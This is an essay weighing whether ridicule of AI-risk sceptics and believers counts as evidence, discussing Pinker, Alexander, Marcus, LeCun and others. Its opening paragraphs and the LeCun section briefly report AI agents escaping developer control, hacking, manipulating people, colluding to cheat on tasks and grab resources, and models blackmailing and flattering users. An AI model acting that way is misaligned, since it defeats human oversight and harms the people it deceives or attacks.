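Incidents of AI systems behaving badly bear more directly on catastrophe than gains in ability do. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, list several in their recap of the year since the book came out. In May 2026 AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet. By July agents were hacking other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic they manipulated people. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and obtain resources and internet access. The recap also covers gains in ability, such as an Anthropic model that could hack as well as a national intelligence service.

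None of this relies on mockery. The review instead emphasizes the book's success, describing it as an instant bestseller praised by people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. Celebrity praise is about as weak as celebrity mockery as evidence of whether a book is right, though Bengio's opinion counts for more because he knows the subject.

To see what the incidents support, it helps to have the argument in steps. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out MIRI's case:

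1. AI ability has no ceiling at the human level.
2. Superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. Building superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

They add that sufficiently aggressive government action could still avert the catastrophe. The argument may have faults, but none of its steps depends on people ridiculing it.

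The escaped agents are evidence for the second and third steps, and they should surprise anyone who thought AI systems would never seek resources unless told to. But the agents were not superintelligent, and developers may learn to train later systems better, so the incidents don't establish either step.

Critics can also explain such incidents without any of this. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, discusses an OpenAI agent that broke into a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme. Korman argues that the breach shows the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. If both sides would have expected an agent to break into a badly protected website, the breach doesn't help decide between them. It would be more telling if agents kept doing such things after developers had seriously tried to train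 them not to, because Korman's remedy of better security would then leave the cause in place.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted AI-doom arguments in print since 2018. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, lost patience with Pinker's social media posts. He complained that Pinker had called people worried about AI "paranoid and preposterous", and had expressed or spread the view that they should be "laughed out of the room". He challenged Pinker to a public debate.

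Alexander complained about ridicule, but he concluded from it only that Pinker owed him an argument. He didn't suggest that the ridicule made catastrophe more likely, so it would be wrong to accuse him of the Galileo gambit.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate, saying that such events reward zingers and depend on who is in the audience. He apologised for any inadvertent offence and denied calling Alexander names. He stood by calling most doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips, and said that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person. That is true, but calling an idea preposterous doesn't refute it.

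Pinker did give reasons. He argues that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, rising from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will improve further, and that nobody has a good reason to place the limit just below human level. He then reviews Pinker's past doubts about AI progress. Pinker already doubted further progress in 2019, when GPT-2 was current. In 2022, models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then another. Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, but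 GPT-4 had no trouble with the sum, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In 2023, Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

These failures are a good reason to distrust Pinker's forecasts of what AI will be able to do. They weaken his argument less, since a model that can count trophies may still need experiments to find out how a cell works. Alexander's other evidence is more relevant. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Newer AI models have also improved at translation, sonnets and political forecasting together. This may be because developers train each model on more of everything, but the resulting models are still better at nearly everything, which is enough to support Alexander's argument.

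An AI wouldn't need to be omniscient to cause a catastrophe. Bensinger and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Having to run experiments might slow such a system down, which would affect how much warning people get, but human scientists also have to run experiments, and they built nuclear weapons.

Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases biological weapons and drones kill the survivors, including preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Wennerberg quotes the same passage and attributes some of the public's indifference to how the warnings are delivered, complaining that one Anthropic researcher announced a more than 10% chance of extinction like "a fun little factoid". Details make a story easier to laugh at, and also less probable,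 since all of them have to come true. But someone who finds the drones and submarines unbelievable has learned very little about the chance that AI kills people in some other way.

Pinker also objects to Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of wiping out humanity, which he notes is higher than the betting odds on Marco Rubio winning the next Republican nomination. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Pinker has a point, since nobody can calculate the figure from past cases, but it applies just as much to an AI-risk sceptic who calls the chance "very small". Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it, so their remaining disagreement is about what kind of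 thing AI is.

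## When sceptics cite the mockery

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has probably written more about being mocked than any other AI sceptic. But he is sceptical of AI's capabilities, and he doesn't think AI is safe. He said in 2026 that self-regulation was not enough (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026), and a week later he warned that AI could lead to deaths (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

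Commentators often confuse doubts about AI's abilities with doubts about its dangers. In 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided people into those who think AI is "real and dangerous" and those who think it is "fake and it sucks", and blamed Gary Marcus for inspiring the second group. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, replied that Newton was wrong about both who the sceptics are and what they believe. Marcus thinks current AI is both overrated and dangerous, partly because people will trust it with jobs where one mistake can kill. Even if he is right about AI's limits, that doesn't make AI-risk sceptics right about its safety.

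### The essay about the wall

In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus*. Deep learning means training large neural networks on examples. OpenAI researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how language models such as GPT-3 get steadily better at predicting text as they grow and train on more data. Marcus replied that predicting words isn't the same as understanding them, and that the laws were only observations, which might stop holding. He proposed hybrid or "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of ordinary software.

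Altman's remark about a "mediocre deep learning skeptic" was one of many responses. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, Marcus calls the reaction "swift and vitriolic" and says thousands of people ridiculed him on Twitter. Greg Brockman of OpenAI posted a picture of the essay's title made with the company's image generator, which garbled the words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined in on Facebook. Marcus later told readers of Fortune (2025) that the field had been "absolutely furious at me". In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, a post from early 2025, he added Elon Musk to the mockers and called the essay "a demonized paper".

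These people knew the subject, but Altman and Brockman were also selling the technology that Marcus had criticised. Marcus suspects that few people read past the title. If so, they were laughing only at the title, and their laughter is poor evidence about the rest of the article. A title saying that deep learning had hit a wall would have annoyed deep learning researchers whether or not it was true.

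### How the essay has aged

| Claim in the 2022 essay | Late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning may already be near diminishing returns | GPT-4 followed a year later, and progress stayed fast | Failed |
| Language models can't reason about basic everyday things, and deep learning struggles with arithmetic | AI solves famous problems in mathematics | True then, false now |
| Making models bigger won't be enough | Later gains also came from new training methods | Mostly held |
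| Bigger models are more fluent but no more trustworthy | Models still make things up, and some have escaped their developers' control | Partly held |
| Scaling laws might not hold forever | Still true | Too safe to count |
| Hybrid systems are the best way forward | AI agents run code and use other conventional software | Too vague to score |
| Deep learning will prove "only a tiny part" of trustworthy AI | No deadline and no way of measuring the parts | Too vague to score |

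Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, explains how Marcus could be partly right about scaling and still be wrong about the wall. Each way of improving AI brings slow gains at first, then fast ones, and then runs out. Researchers meanwhile find another way, so overall progress continues. When reports in late 2024 suggested that the gains from making models bigger were shrinking, OpenAI had just released its first "reasoning" model, which worked through problems step by step before answering. Developers trained such models partly by rewarding them for correct solutions. Marcus was right that the field would need new techniques, but these were mostly deep learning, the approach that had supposedly hit the wall.

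The change is clearest in reasoning. In one of the essay's examples, GPT-3 was given a story about someone drinking cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it, and its continuation said the drinker was dead. In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians think the 166-page proof is correct but have struggled to learn anything from it. Without a test for comprehension, no achievement could disprove a claim that the system still lacks the "genuine comprehension" Marcus asked for in 2022.

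After OpenAI released many more mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the new system might be a real step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or might only be a clever use of the proof-checking software Lean that wouldn't work outside mathematics. He also complained that OpenAI hadn't described its method or said how often it failed. The complaint is fair, because a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts went wrong.

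Marcus's favourite evidence today is the success of hybrids. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, surrounds its language model with conventional software that includes if-then rules with 486 branch points. He says that this, rather than scaling, makes it better. Marcus (2026) calls the trend towards such tools "absolute vindication".

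This is partly right, because a language model that can run a program no longer has to do arithmetic itself. But nearly all useful software contains if-then rules, so almost any product built around a neural network could count as a hybrid. Marcus even counts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 because its developers used fixed rules to check some of its answers during training. The timing also weakens his case. *November Inflection* (2026) dates the turning point in AI programming to November 2025, when Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.5. Programmers had already been using Claude Code for months, so although the rules around the model mattered, the change that autumn seems to have come from a better model.

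Marcus has marked his own essay twice. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, a post from March 2024, he went through 21 of the essay's statements and marked none of them false. Many described the state of AI in 2022, such as that no radiologist had lost a job to it, and so required no foresight. Altman had predicted that computers would soon read legal documents and give medical advice, and the essay answered "Maybe, but maybe not". Marcus scored this as "Pending/still true". The score is hard to dispute because that answer could hardly have turned out false. He also wrote that driverless cars had not been rolled out commercially, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. The only changes he considered were updating the examples and slightly softening the title.

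The 2025 post lists five vindications. Marcus concedes that the essay didn't predict two of them: that there would be only one more giant leap after GPT-3, and that companies with similar models would end up in a price war. He admits one miss, saying the essay didn't anticipate how well OpenAI's research tool Deep Research would work.

Marcus has a better record on business. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) recalls warning in 2023 that AI companies would struggle to make profits because their products were too alike, and most of them still lose money. He concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. But these warnings came after the essay, and they don't support its claims about technology. Companies can lose money on technology that works, as airlines often have.

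### Does Marcus use the gambit?

Marcus comes close to the Galileo gambit in how he tells the story. In slides prepared for the International Monetary Fund, he describes how ridiculing scepticism became a meme in 2022, announces a "plot twist", and then says that the critics changed their position. In an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, he says that "everybody dismissed me" before companies began to get disappointing results from larger training runs. The Galileo legend has the same plot, which encourages the reader to side with the person being laughed at.

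Marcus argues that his predictions came true and that the ridicule was therefore "deeply misplaced". This reverses the Galileo gambit, which treats ridicule as evidence of being right. He could delete every mention of Altman, Brockman, LeCun and Musk without removing any of his five claims of vindication, so the charge that he uses the gambit fails. His argument rests on his track record, and it is weak because he judges his own predictions generously and often makes claims too vague to be proved wrong.

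Marcus also relies on converts. He wrote in November 2023 that the "sweetest vindication of all" was that Altman had seemingly come round to his view. Marcus can't dismiss Altman's laughter as worthless and then give his agreement full weight unless something had changed. It may have, since Altman had by then seen what GPT-4 could and couldn't do, and admitting its limits was against his commercial interest. Even so, Altman's opinion is at best indirect evidence about what later models would do.

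In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus objects to Newton's remark that being a sceptic is "fun", but accepts that people should be sceptical about sceptics too.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun is an AI-risk sceptic with an unusually good excuse for using the gambit. According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, people mocked his ideas about neural networks for decades before those ideas became the basis of modern AI. The interviewer asked whether having been right then made him more confident in his controversial opinions now. LeCun replied that he had always been opinionated and went on to talk about working at Meta, so he did not use the gambit, at least in that interview.

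Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio all championed neural networks when they were unfashionable, and they shared the Turing Award for that work. Hinton and Bengio now fear that AI could be catastrophic, while LeCun doubts it, so their shared record can't show which of them is right about extinction.

LeCun gives other reasons. He told TIME that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which he thinks evolved in species that live in hierarchies. Orangutans are intelligent and mostly solitary, and they don't try to dominate others. He also compared AI with jet airliners, which engineers made safe over decades. He proposed building AI systems that can't produce output that breaks their guardrails.

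The orangutan is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence alone produces ambition. It doesn't rebut the argument that AI will seek power as a means to something else, since more computers would help a machine pursue almost any goal. The AI agents that obtained resources and internet access in 2026 did so without an evolved desire to dominate. As for the airliners, TIME's editors added that trial and error killed thousands of passengers. Trial and error also works only if people are left to investigate the failures.

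LeCun has also done plenty of mocking. He told TIME that some warnings about misuse were like the plots of James Bond villains, and he has called fears of extinction "preposterous", the same word Pinker used. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that he and François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, both likened people who predict AI doom to apocalyptic cults. LeCun added that a few radicals had wealthy donors and great influence over regulators, so opposing them had become necessary. That makes his opponents sound powerful, but he doesn't claim that they are persecuting him or that their power makes him right.

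The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan is blunter. In an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he calls the public debate "a real clown show". He says the fear is that machines will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe out humanity, and he dismisses this as "complete and absolute nonsense". That version is easier to ridicule than MIRI's argument, which doesn't require a machine to come alive or resent anyone. Kaplan's remarks are closer to an appeal to ridicule than to the Galileo gambit. He does take some nearer-term risks seriously, including cyberattacks.

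### "Our work will destroy the world"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) with the sentence "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work. They could easily have used the accusation to present themselves as brave dissenters, but they never mention it again and spend the rest of the essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

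Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables where it needs evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI strange goals that nobody intended, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could shape the brain only indirectly, through genes, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They compare training to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest. The child will very probably grow up to condemn it too. They also think the bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and flattery, looks more human than alien.

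They also doubt that humanity will get only one try. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, but it can't take over the world. If AI passes through a similar stage, developers will have time to notice problems and fix them.

This is a serious case, but the hostility of the sceptics' critics doesn't make it any stronger. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found a weakness in it. An AI doesn't need alien goals to be dangerous, because a single human with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness would be dangerous too. The argument about Microsoft is stronger, but it depends on AI improving slowly enough for people to react, and on AI systems not hiding their faults meanwhile.

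Barnett and colleagues also say that outsiders can unfairly dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares by "simply calling them religious leaders", and that they have tried not to do this themselves. They then compare the book's methods with theology at some length. The comparison is rude, but they support it by explaining which claims they think nobody could test.

### The Inquisition

*The AGI Inquisition* (Monroe, 2026) compares online attacks on critics of the AI industry, including researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, to the Inquisition. Monroe describes misogynistic abuse from an "army of sock puppets" and suspects that companies organised some of it. He links the abuse to the release of GPT-6 Astra and to executives' announcements that AGI had arrived. The abuse is wrong whether or not its targets are right about AI, and Monroe's explanation of it doesn't require them to be right.

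Nobody prominent seems to have likened AI regulators to the Inquisition. The comparison would be poor, because the Inquisition punished Galileo for defending an opinion, whereas a law that stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model would still let its chief executive say publicly that the model was harmless.

### When the charge misleads

No one seems to have published an accusation that Marcus, LeCun or Barnett and colleagues use the Galileo gambit, so none of them has had to answer one. The judgements above are based on their own words, and other readers may disagree.

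An accusation can also be unfair when it is partly correct. Suppose Tom tells Maya's friends, "You all laughed at me, so I must be on to something. Besides, every AI system so far has needed people to keep its data centre running." Maya answers that this is the Galileo gambit. She is right about his first sentence, but the second is a separate argument, and she hasn't answered it. She could reply that robots may one day do the maintenance, or that an AI could keep people alive until they do. Tom might have good answers to both, but they won't discuss them if she thinks naming the fallacy has settled the matter.

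The label "Galileo gambit" can also work as mockery, because it groups Tom with quacks and Bigfoot believers before anyone has looked at his evidence. If Maya's friends laugh at the comparison and stop listening, they make the opposite error by dismissing his claim without examining it. They can avoid this by ignoring Tom's sentence about the laughter and replying to the one about the data centre.
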